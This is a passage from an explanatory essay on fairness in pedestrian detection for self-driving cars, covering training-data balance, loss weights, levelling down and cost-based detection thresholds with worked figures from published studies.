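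Recall was lowest for Black faces in every version, including the one trained on all groups. Moussi and colleagues report that the training data had more images of White faces and about the same number for each of the other groups, so the number of examples can't explain why the detector found fewer Black faces than Asian or Indian ones. Something else must contribute, such as how training works or how cameras record darker skin in poor light.

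The results for sex show why a smaller gap is not always an improvement. When the training data included everyone, recall was 0.760 for women and 0.730 for men. Without women in the training data, it was 0.745 for women and 0.731 for men. The disparity fell by half, from 0.015 to 0.007, but almost entirely because the detector found fewer women. Philosophers call this levelling down, because it reduces inequality by making the better-served group worse off with almost no benefit to the other.

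These differences are small and come from three runs of one detector, with labels from one person, and a face at a parade is a different target from a pedestrian at dusk. But unlike a comparison of finished detectors, the experiment changes little besides the training data. It suggests that leaving a group out can make the detector worse at finding that group, by an amount that depends on how much the group has in common with those who remain.

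### Balanced for what?

Developers who want to improve their data need to decide what mixture to aim for. One option is to match what appears on real streets. Chan and colleagues wanted a dataset that covered everyday traffic with as little bias as possible, so they kept the data and the training loss as they were and changed the decision rule, dividing each class's probability by its prior. Average recall for people rose from 48.1% to 73.1%, while precision fell from 61.1% to 37.4%. This approach is attractive because the network's probabilities still reflect real traffic, and anyone who disagrees with the rule can replace it without retraining the network.

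The people who appear in street images depend on where and when the images were recorded. Cordts and colleagues counted an average of 7.0 people per image in Cityscapes and 0.8 in KITTI, whose images show quieter suburbs. The share of children depends on whether the recording car passes a school at half past eight in the morning or at eleven at night. If wheelchair users are rare on the streets, even a representative sample will contain too few of them for a model to learn from, whatever decision rule is applied afterwards.

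Another answer is to collect equal numbers from every group. This gives each group a similar chance to influence the network, but it is hard to achieve. The most common category in *nuScenes* has 10,000 labels for every one in the rarest, so equal numbers would mean discarding nearly all the common objects or repeating the rare ones thousands of times. Someone must also decide which groups to equalise. Two age groups, two skin tones, day and night, and walking or using a wheelchair already make 16 combinations. Equal numbers would still not guarantee equal recall, as the results for Black, Asian and Indian faces show.

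A third possibility is to include people in proportion to their vulnerability. In *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) argue that people with wheelchairs, walkers or canes need dedicated datasets because they are more vulnerable than other road users, although there are few of them. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent injuries. But vulnerability has no obvious scale. Someone can be vulnerable because an impact would injure them badly, because they cannot jump out of the way or because drivers fail to notice them. This approach also lets judgements about harm alter the network's probabilities, and Jeffrey wanted to keep the two separate. A network trained on images in which every tenth person uses a wheelchair will overestimate the probability that a person on a real street uses one.

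The objection is right about priors, but it is no reason to withhold examples. Developers can collect many pictures of wheelchair users because failing to detect one would be so bad, and then adjust the model's priors to match how often wheelchair users appear on real streets. They still have to justify spending money on those pictures rather than on others. Cordts and colleagues found a similar trade-off with weather. Training specifically for cloudy or sunny conditions improved results in those conditions, but not on a balanced mixture of both.

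### Finding or making pictures of rare people

The most direct remedy is to take more pictures. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026), which describes a system that adjusts traffic lights for slower pedestrians, found only one public dataset with labels for children, elderly people and wheelchair users. Liu and colleagues made their own dataset by recording more than 28,000 images in a car park in Montreal, with labels for nine kinds of pedestrian, including people pushing an empty wheelchair and people resting on a walker.

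The dataset is less varied than its number of images suggests. All of the images come from three videos recorded on one day with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. The people using them were graduate students, none of whom needed a mobility aid, so the dataset may not show how someone moves after years in a wheelchair. The camera was also on a four-metre pole, well above the height of a windscreen. By contrast, Rasch and Pai (2026) photographed pedestrians, cyclists and e-scooters in Gothenburg over a year for *MicroVision*. They collected only about 8,000 images, but from almost 2,000 separate scenes. If a network has to detect people who were not in its training data, the number of different people and places in that data probably matters more than the number of images.

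Resampling is cheaper because it reuses existing pictures, but the network sees the same few examples of a rare class more often instead of seeing new ones. Ma and colleagues describe an earlier method that repeated scenes with rare objects and pasted copies of those objects into other scenes. It helped with moderately rare classes such as bicycles but made no significant difference for the rarest, such as pushchairs.

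Their own method combines a lidar detector, which locates objects well, with a camera detector that can learn from large collections of ordinary photographs. On the rarest classes, the best version had an average precision of 29.2, compared with 9.2 for a strong 2026 detector trained on camera and lidar data together. Both scored about 80 on common classes. When the researchers replaced the camera detector's output with the annotators' own boxes, average precision on the rarest classes rose to 73.6, so most of the remaining difficulty seems to be in recognising these objects in the camera image.

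Developers can also generate images of the kinds of people missing from the training data. *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2025) proposes finding the characteristics that a system recognises worst, then using an image generator to produce pedestrians who have them from a written description of pose, background and appearance. Developers can make as many of these images as they want, but they must already know where the system is weak, and they are unlikely to learn this from a test set with three wheelchair users.

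Synthetic people also reflect their designers' assumptions. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) trained a roadside lidar detector on virtual copies of real streets. These contained no walking pedestrians, so the researchers built some out of simple rounded shapes, all in mid-stride and between 1.6 and 1.9 metres tall, which excluded small children and wheelchair users. The virtual streets also lacked ordinary clutter, and on real data two thirds of the confident pedestrian detections were bollards, bins, signposts, shrubs and parked bikes. The detector evidently needed examples of things that resemble people as well as examples of people, so the researchers added eight kinds of artificial clutter to the training data.

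Synthetic pictures can also be unrealistic. *PCICF* (2025) notes that some pedestrian simulators were designed with little attention to how things look, which may make them unsuitable for checking that a system is safe. A good score on synthetic toddlers is weak evidence that a system will detect real ones. Synthetic pictures may still be the only reasonable way to obtain some examples, such as toddlers in traffic, because photographing real ones there would put them in danger.

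### When the person is only a few pixels

Some people are hard to detect because they appear small in the image, and balancing the dataset doesn't change that. The pedestrian 22 metres ahead in the calculation by Feifel and colleagues is about 190 pixels tall. If that is an adult of 1.75 metres, a one-metre child in the same place is about 109 pixels tall and covers about a third of the area. Fernández Llorca and colleagues mention this as a reason to expect worse results for children, since detectors are known to do worse on small figures.

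Cordts and colleagues measured how much detail is lost when an image is shrunk, without using a network. They reduced the annotators' own labels to half the resolution, enlarged them again and scored the result as if it were a prediction. The ordinary score hardly changed, but the version that gives small objects more weight clearly fell. Many networks shrink their images by this much or more to save time and memory. Lidar has a similar limit, because a small object reflects few of its laser pulses. According to Ma and colleagues, even humans struggle to find a pushchair in lidar data.

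The design of the network can affect how well it detects small figures, though. Liu and colleagues trained seven detectors on the same images. YOLOX, the best overall, had an average precision of 49.9 on medium-sized figures but only 14.8 on those no larger than 32 by 32 pixels. CenterNet did almost as well on small figures (46.9) as on medium ones (48.9). Developers can also use a camera with a higher resolution or make the car drive more slowly. A slower car needs less distance to stop, so it can still stop in time if it detects the child later, when the child takes up more of the image.

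## What do weights in the training loss change, and at whose expense?

A loss weight multiplies the penalty for errors on one class or group, so that training does more to reduce them. An engineer can change a weight in seconds, while collecting pictures of children or wheelchair users takes money and time. But using a weight to protect some people usually leaves somebody else worse off, and in some networks it has much less effect than the engineer expects.

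### What a weight of 5 does

Let q(k | x) be the probability that the network gives to class k for a patch with appearance x, and let y be the class on the label. The ordinary cross-entropy loss for the patch is −ln q(y | x). The weighted version is

−w(y) × ln q(y | x)

where w(y) is the weight of the labelled class. If the grey patch at dusk shows a person, a weight of 5 on people raises its loss from 1.61 to 8.05.

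To see how this changes the network's answers, suppose there is unlimited training data and the network is flexible enough to learn any pattern. Take all the patches that look exactly like x. A share p(k | x) of them belongs to class k, but the network has to give them all the same answer because it cannot tell them apart. Their average loss is the sum, over all classes, of

−w(k) × p(k | x) × ln q(k | x)

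Giving class k slightly more probability reduces this loss at a rate of w(k) p(k | x) / q(k | x). If the rate were higher for person than for road, training could reduce the loss further by moving some probability from road to person. At the lowest possible loss, the rate must therefore be the same for every class, which means that q(k | x) is proportional to w(k) × p(k | x). Since the outputs add up to 1,

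q(k | x) = w(k) p(k | x) / [sum of w(j) p(j | x) over all classes j]

With equal weights, the network would output the true probabilities. With a weight of 5 on people and 1 on road, the grey patch gets 5 × 0.2 = 1 for person and 0.8 for road, so the network would output a probability of 1 / 1.8, or about 0.56, for person. Fivefold sampling gave the same result, and dividing the odds by 5 recovers the true odds here too.

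The highest-probability rule now reports a person whenever the true probability is above one in six. In every hundred patches like the grey one, this replaces 20 misses with 80 false alarms. This is worse for the car's passengers, and for anyone driving close behind when it brakes for a shadow.

A heavier weight on children within the class "person" acts like sampling them more often, so in the ideal case the network still detects adults just as well. The extra false alarms come from objects that could be mistaken for a child, such as litter bins. If the network is too small to learn both groups well, the heavier weight on children can lead it to make more errors on adults.

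### Whose errors the common schemes count

Engineers rarely choose a weight by asking how bad an error is. They usually take it from a formula.

The most common formula weights each class by one divided by its share of the training data. In the Volkswagen images, a person pixel would count about 115 times as much as a pixel of drivable surface. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains that, with unlimited data, this inverse-frequency scheme optimises balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. Every class then counts equally, however many pixels it covers.

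That suits road scenes better than counting pixels, but it protects people only because they are rare. A class for bicycle racks would get the same weight if it were equally rare. If the developers collected more pictures of people, the weight on each would fall. The list of classes also matters, because splitting "person" into adult, child, worker and police officer gives people four shares of the total instead of one. Developers often soften the formula, for instance by taking the square root of the frequency, which would reduce the weight of 115 to about 11.

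Median-frequency weighting sets each class's weight to the median class frequency divided by that class's own frequency, usually measured only in images where the class appears. Suppose buses appear in 5% of images and fill 20% of each, while people appear in every image and fill 1%. Both make up 1% of all pixels, so inverse-frequency weighting treats them alike, but median-frequency weighting gives a person pixel 20 times the weight of a bus pixel. It favours things that look small over things that seldom appear, so it helps distant pedestrians more than rare vehicles that fill the picture.

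The focal loss, developed for object detection, gives more weight to examples that are hard for the network, whatever their class. It multiplies the ordinary loss by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability the network gives to the correct class and γ is often set to 2. An example with q = 0.9 then keeps 1% of its ordinary loss, while one with q = 0.2 keeps 64%. This is useful because a detector evaluates a huge number of candidate boxes, most of which obviously contain no object.

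The focal loss gives more relative weight to examples the model classifies poorly, so no one has to name a group that deserves protection. A half-hidden pedestrian gets more weight, but so does a bollard that an annotator has mislabelled as a person. The focal loss also distorts the predicted probabilities. For patches that show a person 20% of the time, the output that minimises the loss with γ = 2 is about 0.37. The usual rule of picking the most probable class would still report road, but anyone who read 0.37 as a frequency would overestimate the risk.

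Worst-group training tries to reduce only the error rate of the worst-performing group. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that measures each group's errors on images held back from training, adds examples from the group that does worst, and repeats. This makes the priority explicit, but it can greatly increase errors for everyone else. If a detector missed 20% of wheelchair users and 5% of other pedestrians, changing these figures to 19% and 18% would count as an improvement. Developers must also decide which groups to compare, and they need enough test images of each to tell which does worst.

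### Why weights can wear off

The derivation assumed that many identical-looking patches have different labels, which prevents the network from fitting every label. In a real training set, almost every image is unique, and a large network can learn the correct label for each one. Once it does, its loss is close to zero, and multiplying that loss by 5 makes little difference.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this by training networks to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the effect had largely gone. On an average test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the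 label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting values. The first figure is somewhat inflated because each of the 17 answers was a majority vote of nine networks, but the weights clearly no longer mattered much.

Let m be the logarithm of the odds that the network gives to the correct class. When m is large, the cross-entropy loss is roughly e^−m, and five times that is e^−(m − 1.6). A weight of 5 therefore has the same effect as lowering m by 1.6, which matters when m is 1 but hardly at all when m is 30. As training continues, m keeps growing, so the boundary between the classes ends up depending on where the training examples lie, regardless of their weights.

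Removing examples did have a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the training pictures of one animal, the networks classified more test images as the other animal, and weights meant to compensate did not restore the balance. A weight of 5 therefore does not have the same effect as five times as many different pictures.

Some standard training techniques preserved part of the effect. L2 regularisation did so by penalising large values of the network's adjustable numbers, which keeps m from growing indefinitely. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, a small 2025 study on the same kind of images, also found that L2 regularisation helped. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, seemed to help too, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton point out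 that the weight is hard to interpret because its real strength now depends on the amount of regularisation. An engineer who has decided that missed people should count five times as much cannot assume that a weight of 5 will produce a network that reflects that decision.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of the fading effect. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposed a way around it, using a loss that falls more slowly as the network becomes confident. If the loss falls like 1/m, where m measures that confidence, then multiplying the loss by five gives 1/(m/5), which is the same as dividing m by five. Because the weight changes m by a factor instead of a fixed amount, its effect doesn't become negligible as m grows. On an unbalanced set of photographs, weighting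 gave better results with this kind of loss than with cross-entropy.

Another option is to stop training early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the others. With the ordinary loss, it could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but the two rare ones only by step 183. With inverse-frequency weights, it learned all four at a similar pace and had made balanced progress by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the last distinction takes about √R times as long to learn as the first, where R is the ratio of common to rare examples. Suitable weights reduce this to at most 1.41 times, whatever R is. The model eventually reaches the same solution with or without weights, so they help the rare classes only if training stops before then.

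Weights also work when developers keep most of a trained network fixed and retrain only its last layer, as Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, found. But the best weight is then larger than the ratio of common to rare examples. Their formula for two classes is

best weight = r + (r − 1) × δ / (2π − δ)

Here r is the ratio of common to rare examples, π is the rare class's share of the data, and δ is the number of features entering the last layer divided by the number of retraining examples. If one example in five is rare and there are five retraining examples per feature, r is 4, and π and δ are both 0.2. The formula gives 7, so the usual weight of 4 is too low to equalise the errors. If δ reaches 2π, no weight can equalise them.

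The formula assumes idealised data and a squared-error loss, but the pattern also appeared in real photographs. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, Stromberg and colleagues retrained the last layer to recognise straight hair, which 21% of the people had. With only 20 retraining images, their larger weight gave a much lower error for the worse-served class than the usual weight did. In their theoretical analysis, weighting also did better than discarding common examples until the classes were equal in size, because discarding data increased the errors on both classes.

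The models in these experiments classify whole images or, in one of Byrd and Lipton's tests, pairs of sentences, so the results may not hold for street scenes. A segmentation network labels millions of pixels, including blurred ones where a coat meets the asphalt, and developers may stop training long before it fits them all. Byrd and Lipton's language model needed over 100 passes through the training data for the effect of extreme weights to settle, although people usually train such models for three or four. Weights probably keep some of their effect in a street-scene network, but developers can find out how much only by measuring misses and false alarms after training.

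### An early test on pedestrians

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) found in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* that detectors scored somewhat better on lighter-skinned pedestrians, then tried weighting the training loss by skin tone. They used images from BDD100K and asked online workers to sort the larger pedestrians in the training images into two groups by skin tone. The training data had 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people, so with equal weights the lighter-skinned group had about 3.5 times as much influence on the loss.

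The researchers trained Faster R-CNN, a leading detector at the time, with five weights on darker-skinned people and averaged ten training runs for each weight. The table shows two versions of average precision. The first is the standard version, which averages over several overlap requirements. In the second, a box counts as correct only if it overlaps the annotator's box by at least 0.75.

| Weight | Lighter | Darker | Gap | Lighter (strict) | Darker (strict) | Gap (strict) |
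|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 51.8 | 2.8 | 59.8 | 53.5 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 55.3 | 53.3 | 2.0 | 60.8 | 55.7 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 55.8 | 53.9 | 1.9 | 63.4 | 58.3 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 56.4 | 53.9 | 2.5 | 63.0 | 57.3 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 55.8 | 54.0 | 1.8 | 62.1 | 56.3 | 5.8 |

Every heavier weight improved the scores of both groups and slightly narrowed the gap between them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the problem people attribute to too little data is partly due to too little emphasis during training, which weighting can address.

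Surprisingly, lighter-skinned people also benefited from the heavier weight on darker-skinned people. One possible reason is that the researchers kept the weight on everything else at 1, so the change also made people as a whole count more relative to the background. Giving all pedestrians a heavier weight might have had much the same effect.

The evidence that the gap narrowed is weak. The test images contained only 100 darker-skinned people, and Wilson and colleagues calculated that the score for this group could be off by up to 17 points. Confirming even a five-point gap would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. When a box needed an overlap of only 0.5 to count as correct, the groups' scores were within about a point of each other at every weight. This looser standard is more relevant to whether the car notices somebody at all.

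### Closing the gap by making detection worse

A gap can also shrink because the better-served group does worse, as happened when Moussi and colleagues left women out of their training data. Zietlow and colleagues found that this levelling down was common among methods designed to make vision systems fairer. They tested a range of existing methods on CelebA, including oversampling and adding a penalty to the loss for unequal results. The networks had to recognise attributes such as glasses, and the researchers compared accuracy for people labelled male with accuracy for everyone else. The methods lowered accuracy for both groups, including the one that was already worse off.

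Zietlow and colleagues attribute this to the same property that makes the effect of weights fade. A large network makes almost no errors on its training images, so the groups are already equal there and a penalty on the difference has nothing to correct. The gap appears only on new images, where the network generalises better for one group than for the other. A method that makes the network worse in general can still reduce this gap if it harms the better-served group more, just as a network that gave random answers would have no gap.

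Their remedy was to create more varied training images by blending similar faces with an image generator. With 10,000 real training images, accuracy for the worse-served group rose from 85.7% to 85.9%, while the gap in recall between the sexes grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points. Judging by the gap alone would have meant rejecting a network that was slightly more accurate for the worse-served group. But in their main comparison of methods, the blended images also reduced recall, which would be a bad trade-off if the task were to find pedestrians.

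The researchers found a trade-off when they divided people into four groups, by sex and by whether they had the attribute. With 160,000 training images, concentrating the new images on whichever group did worst raised that group's accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1%, but lowered overall accuracy from 87.4% to 85.8%. This is not levelling down in the objectionable sense, because the loss to some people made possible a gain for others who were worse off.

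Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain the moral difference with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. A hospital using it could first reclassify some uncertain Black patients as high risk. This would find more cancers but also lead to some unnecessary scans, and the hospital could continue until there were too many false alarms. If a gap remained, it could then reclassify some uncertain white patients as low risk. This would close the gap only by missing more cancers in white patients, without helping any Black patients.

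Many methods make the groups equal by improving results for one and worsening them for the other. They do both because changing decisions in the most uncertain cases reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such cases. Researchers often report only the size of the gap, so readers cannot tell who gained and who lost.

Strict egalitarians defend equalising because they hold that inequality is bad in itself, so removing it improves matters in at least one respect even if nobody is better off. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite Kuppler and colleagues, who argue that nobody has an obvious claim to fewer prediction errors than anyone else. This argument has some force for pedestrians, who have done nothing to deserve a higher or lower chance of being overlooked. But it supports reducing the higher risk at least as well as raising the lower one. Most egalitarians also care about how well off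 people are, and a car made to overlook adults as often as children would injure more people.

A better defence appeals to what equality leads to later. When opponents went to court to stop same-sex couples from marrying in Benton County, Oregon, the county stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the legal question was settled. This was a temporary measure to support equal marriage, and gay and lesbian people understood it that way. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that developers could do something similar by making a system worse for the majority, so that its owner could not profitably sell it until it worked for everyone. A car maker might fix its problem with wheelchair users sooner if its other customers were also at risk.

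They reply that this justification rarely fits what developers do. The county had a stated aim and a plan to restore the benefit, whereas most levelling down in machine learning is an unnoticed result of how people define and measure fairness. Detection is also not a scarce good, so missing more adults does not free up any detections for children. In the case of cars, a regulator could put the same pressure on the maker by keeping the car off the road, without putting pedestrians at risk.

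Levelling down can also insult the people it is supposed to help. Mittelstadt and colleagues recall that Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools after a court ordered it to desegregate them. Black and white residents were then equally without public pools, but the city had made clear that it would rather close the pools than integrate them.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum for every group instead of requiring equal results. A developer might require the system to find at least 95% of the people in each group. Making the better-served group worse off would not help meet that minimum. The researchers tested the idea on census data by choosing separate cut-offs for men and women. They could raise the rate of favourable decisions for women without lowering it for men, though this reduced accuracy somewhat. Separate cut-offs would be harder to apply in a car,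 because the system would have to recognise that a faint shape was a child before it could select the right cut-off. Its developers would have to meet the minimum with better data, heavier weights or a lower cut-off for everyone.

A minimum for recall is also not enough by itself. A detector that reported a person everywhere would satisfy it for every group, as Zietlow and colleagues note about similar measures, but the car would never move. The developers therefore need to limit false alarms too, and the lower the limit, the harder it is to reach the minimum for the people who are most difficult to detect.

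## How do decision rules and thresholds turn probabilities into detections?

Developers who want a minimum recall for every group can improve the data and the loss weights, but they still have to choose how high the estimated probability must be for the system to report a person. They make this choice in the decision rule, the last of the three places where value judgements enter the system.

### Choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost

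Suppose a car maker judges that missing a person is five times as bad as reporting one who is not there, so it gives a miss a confusion cost of 5 and a false alarm a cost of 1. For the grey patch at dusk, the answer "road" is wrong with probability 0.2, so its expected cost is 0.2 × 5 = 1. The answer "person" is wrong with probability 0.8, so its expected cost is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. A cost-based rule picks the answer with the lower expected cost, which is how Jeffrey's skater reasoned about the ice. Here that answer is "person", even though the patch is probably road.

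With more than two classes, the designers fill in a table called a confusion cost matrix. It contains a cost c(k, y) for predicting class k when the true class is y, and correct answers cost nothing. For a patch with appearance x, the rule picks the class k with the smallest value of

sum of c(k, y) × p(y | x) over all classes y

Only the ratios between the costs matter. As Chan and colleagues point out, multiplying every cost by the same number leaves the answer unchanged.

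The usual rule of picking the most probable class is a special case of this one. Suppose every confusion has the same cost, C, and correct predictions cost nothing. The expected cost of predicting class k is then C times the combined probability of all the other classes, or C × (1 − p(k | x)), which is smallest for the class with the largest p(k | x). An engineer who keeps the usual rule therefore gets the same labels as one who assigns the same cost to every confusion.

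With two classes, the rule reduces to a threshold. If p is the probability of a person, answering "road" has an expected cost of c_miss × p, and answering "person" has an expected cost of c_FA × (1 − p), where FA stands for false alarm. Reporting a person is cheaper when

p > c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss)

With costs of 1 and 5, the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%, and the grey patch is above it.

| One miss is as bad as | Report a person above |
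|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 50% |
| 5 false alarms | 16.7% |
| 10 false alarms | 9.1% |
| 100 false alarms | 1.0% |
| 1,000 false alarms | 0.1% |

The formula also gives the relative weight of misses and false alarms that a threshold implies. Ultralytics, which many developers use to run YOLO detectors, discards boxes scoring below 0.25 by default. If the scores were calibrated, this would amount to treating a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm.

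Researchers often choose the threshold that maximises the F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall. This choice also implies how many false alarms a miss counts as. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, calculated that for their detector a miss counted as about 1.8 false alarms. This figure is 2 / F1 − 1, where F1 is the best score the detector can reach, so it is 3 for a poor detector with a best F1 of 0.5 and about 1.2 for a good one with 0.9. Maximising F1 therefore gives less weight to a missed person as the detector gets better, which is hard to defend on moral grounds.

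Some people would refuse to assign any finite cost to missing a person. Chan and colleagues mention a strict rule that never permits confusing a human with another object, which in the formula means an infinite cost for a miss and a threshold of zero. But a segmentation network gives every class at least a tiny probability, so the system would label the whole street as people.

### Three ways to make the same change

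Either sampling people five times as often or giving them a loss weight of 5 also led the system to report a person whenever the true probability of one exceeded one in six. This follows from choosing the prediction with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose a mistake on class y carries a penalty of w(y), whatever the system predicted instead. The expected penalty for predicting k is the sum of w(y) × p(y | x) over all classes, minus w(k) × p(k | x), so the best prediction is the class with the largest w(k) × p(k | x). Training with loss weights w(k), or sampling each class w(k) times as often, gives probabilities proportional to this product. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, applying the weights through the training data, the loss or the decision rule therefore produces the same labels.

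Taylor and colleagues tested part of this with a model built from many small decision trees, which estimated how likely each of a detector's boxes was to contain a real object. They compared moving the model's threshold with training a separate, weighted model for each balance between misses and false alarms. The weighted totals of misses and false alarms differed by at most 0.3%. The model was small and had 3.3 million boxes to learn from, so it was close to the ideal case.

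When a large neural network is trained on only a few thousand street scenes, loss weights can lose their effect during training. A threshold always has its full effect, but it cannot make up for missing training examples.

A loss weight is one number per class, while a cost matrix can also take account of what the system predicted instead. Suppose a patch has a probability of 0.8 of being road, 0.1 of being a pedestrian and 0.1 of being a cyclist. With a weight of 5 on both pedestrians and cyclists, the products are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, so the system reports road. But confusing a pedestrian with a cyclist does little harm, since the car will avoid both. If the matrix assigns a cost of 0.5 to that confusion, 5 to missing either of them and 1 to a false alarm, the expected cost is 1.0 for "road" and 0.85 for "pedestrian". Road is no longer the best choice because the matrix combines the probabilities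 of a pedestrian and a cyclist, which the weights treat separately.

Sampling and loss weights can favour a group that has no class of its own. For example, designers can give children more weight within the class "person" during training. A decision rule cannot favour children in this way, because it uses only the probability of "person".

Developers also have to avoid making the same correction twice. If one team trains with a weight of 5 on people and another then applies a decision rule that treats a missed person as five times as bad as a false alarm, the two corrections together multiply the odds of a person by 25. The system will then report a person whenever the true probability is above 1/26, or about 4%, which neither team intended. Leaving the training unweighted avoids this. Chan and colleagues note that producing a second set of labels with a different rule takes almost no extra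 computation, so developers can compare several rules on the same outputs.

### Costs taken from class frequencies

Designers who would rather not choose costs can derive them from the data. The maximum likelihood rule picks the class k with the largest p(x | k), which is the class for which the patch x is most typical. By Bayes' theorem, this class also has the largest p(k | x) / p(k), where p(k) is the class prior. The rule therefore gives every mistake a cost of 1 / p(k), where k is the true class. With the overall pixel frequencies in the Volkswagen images as priors, a missed person would count as much as about 115 false alarms, and the threshold would be about 0.9%.

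Chan and colleagues took the idea from research on heart disease. Because few people have the disease, the maximum likelihood rule makes more wrong diagnoses in total but misses fewer of those who are ill. It had a similar effect on 200 Volkswagen test images. The share of "person" patches that the network missed entirely fell from 36% to 17%. Each patch was a connected group of pixels, so several people standing together could count as one. But the network reported 857 patches, compared with 289 under the usual rule and 368 marked by the annotators. The new rule also made people look larger, because the two rules differed mostly at the edges of objects, where maximum likelihood favoured the rarer class.

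The rule penalises misses according to how rare a class is, which has little to do with harm. People made up 0.22% of the pixels and information signs 0.67%, so if the rule used overall frequencies, it would penalise a missed sign a third as heavily as a missed person. In the experiment, recall for signs rose from 33.6% to 57.0%, while precision fell from 67.6% to 36.9%. Chan and colleagues calculated a separate prior for each position in the image instead of using overall frequencies. Pavement almost never appears near the top of a picture, so the rule penalised missing it there extremely heavily, and the system mislabelled scattered specks in the upper part of the image as pavement.

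### Three cost matrices on the same images

Chan and colleagues also chose costs deliberately, to see how much the costs would change the predictions. They used DeepLabv3+, a segmentation network already trained on Cityscapes, and sorted its 19 classes into six groups to reduce the number of costs. They then applied three cost matrices to the same probabilities: an "altruistic" one that prioritised other road users, especially pedestrians, an "egoistic" one based only on the interests of the car's passenger, and one with equal costs.

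The costs in the altruistic and egoistic matrices ranged from 1 to 1,000. In the altruistic matrix, the cost was 1,000 for most ways of missing a person and 1 for most false reports of a person, so a probability of about 0.1% could be enough for the system to report a person. The table gives results for the parts of the image where street or pavement is the most common class.

| | Altruistic | Equal costs | Egoistic |
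|---|---|---|---|
| People, street: recall | 99.81% | 94.98% | 70.07% |
| People, street: precision | 41.12% | 89.87% | 93.88% |
| People, pavement: recall | 99.86% | 93.93% | 54.81% |
| People, pavement: precision | 39.42% | 88.36% | 95.07% |
| Buildings, street: recall | 93.65% | 94.94% | 99.93% |
| Buildings, street: precision | 22.56% | 80.99% | 15.15% |

Gaining the last few percentage points of recall added many false detections. With equal costs, the decision rule found 95 of every 100 pixels in the street region that showed a person, and wrongly labelled about 11 others as person. With the altruistic matrix, it found almost all 100 but wrongly labelled about 143 others. Each additional correct pixel came with about 27 additional false ones.

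With the egoistic matrix, the system missed almost half of the person pixels on the pavement, where somebody may be about to step into the road. Most of the pixels it labelled "building" in the street region were something else, probably including some of the missed people. This may be less serious in practice than it sounds, because a car would also avoid driving into a building, but it would treat those people as stationary.

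The percentages are also shares of pixels, so a recall of 70% means that the system missed 30% of the pixels showing people, not three people in ten. Chan and colleagues found that the network's errors mainly affected people partly hidden behind cars or round corners, and that it usually missed only small parts of them.

They chose the numbers ad hoc and did not claim that these accurately represented altruism or egoism. Other matrices would give different results, some more extreme. The network dates from 2018, and if a newer one made more confident predictions, its labels would probably change less under the same costs, because costs matter only where the probabilities leave some doubt. If the network gives a patch a 0.1% probability of being a person, even a cost ratio of 100 doesn't change the label. The experiment did not examine how a car would drive with each set of labels. Chan and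 colleagues later used an online survey to ask the public to choose the costs.

### Why costs need calibrated probabilities

A threshold of 1/6 balances misses against false alarms as intended only if one in six patches rated 1/6 shows a person. Suppose the network gives a rating of 0.1 to patches that show a person 20% of the time. The rule labels them all as road, so every hundred of these patches produce 20 misses, with a total cost of 100. Labelling them all as person would have cost 80. The maker hasn't changed the stated costs, but the car now behaves as if misses mattered less.

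Taylor and colleagues observed this in fog. They fitted their decision-tree model to the boxes that YOLOv8x, a detector trained on everyday photographs, produced on 21,831 frames from BDD100K. On other BDD100K images, the model's probabilities were off by 0.11 percentage points on average. They then tested it on DAWN, a collection of about 1,000 real traffic images taken in fog, rain, snow and sand. In fog, boxes that the model gave about a 9.1% chance of containing a real object contained one 17% of the time.

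A threshold of 9.1% means that a miss counts as much as ten false alarms, and a threshold of 17% means that it counts as much as about five. In fog, the system would therefore discard boxes as if a miss were half as bad as the developer had decided. Taylor and colleagues plan to correct the probabilities separately for each kind of weather, but had not yet run their main evaluation when they reported these figures in November 2026.

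Developers who need only one threshold do not need calibrated probabilities. They can try every possible threshold on labelled images, add up the misses and false alarms, weighted by how serious each is, and keep the threshold with the lowest total. This requires only that real objects tend to score higher than false ones. The chosen threshold may be wrong for streets or weather that the images do not include.

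### One threshold, two miss rates

Even perfectly calibrated probabilities do not give everyone the same chance of being detected. Suppose there are 100 people on lit streets and 100 on unlit ones. On the lit streets, 95 people appear in patches that the network rates as 80% likely to show a person, and 5 appear in patches rated at 10%. On the unlit streets, these numbers are 60 and 40. The ratings can be correct in both places, with a person in four in five of the 80% patches and one in ten of the 10% patches. A threshold of 1/6, applied to every patch, then misses 5% of the people on lit streets and 40% of those on unlit ones, because people in the dark get low ratings more often.

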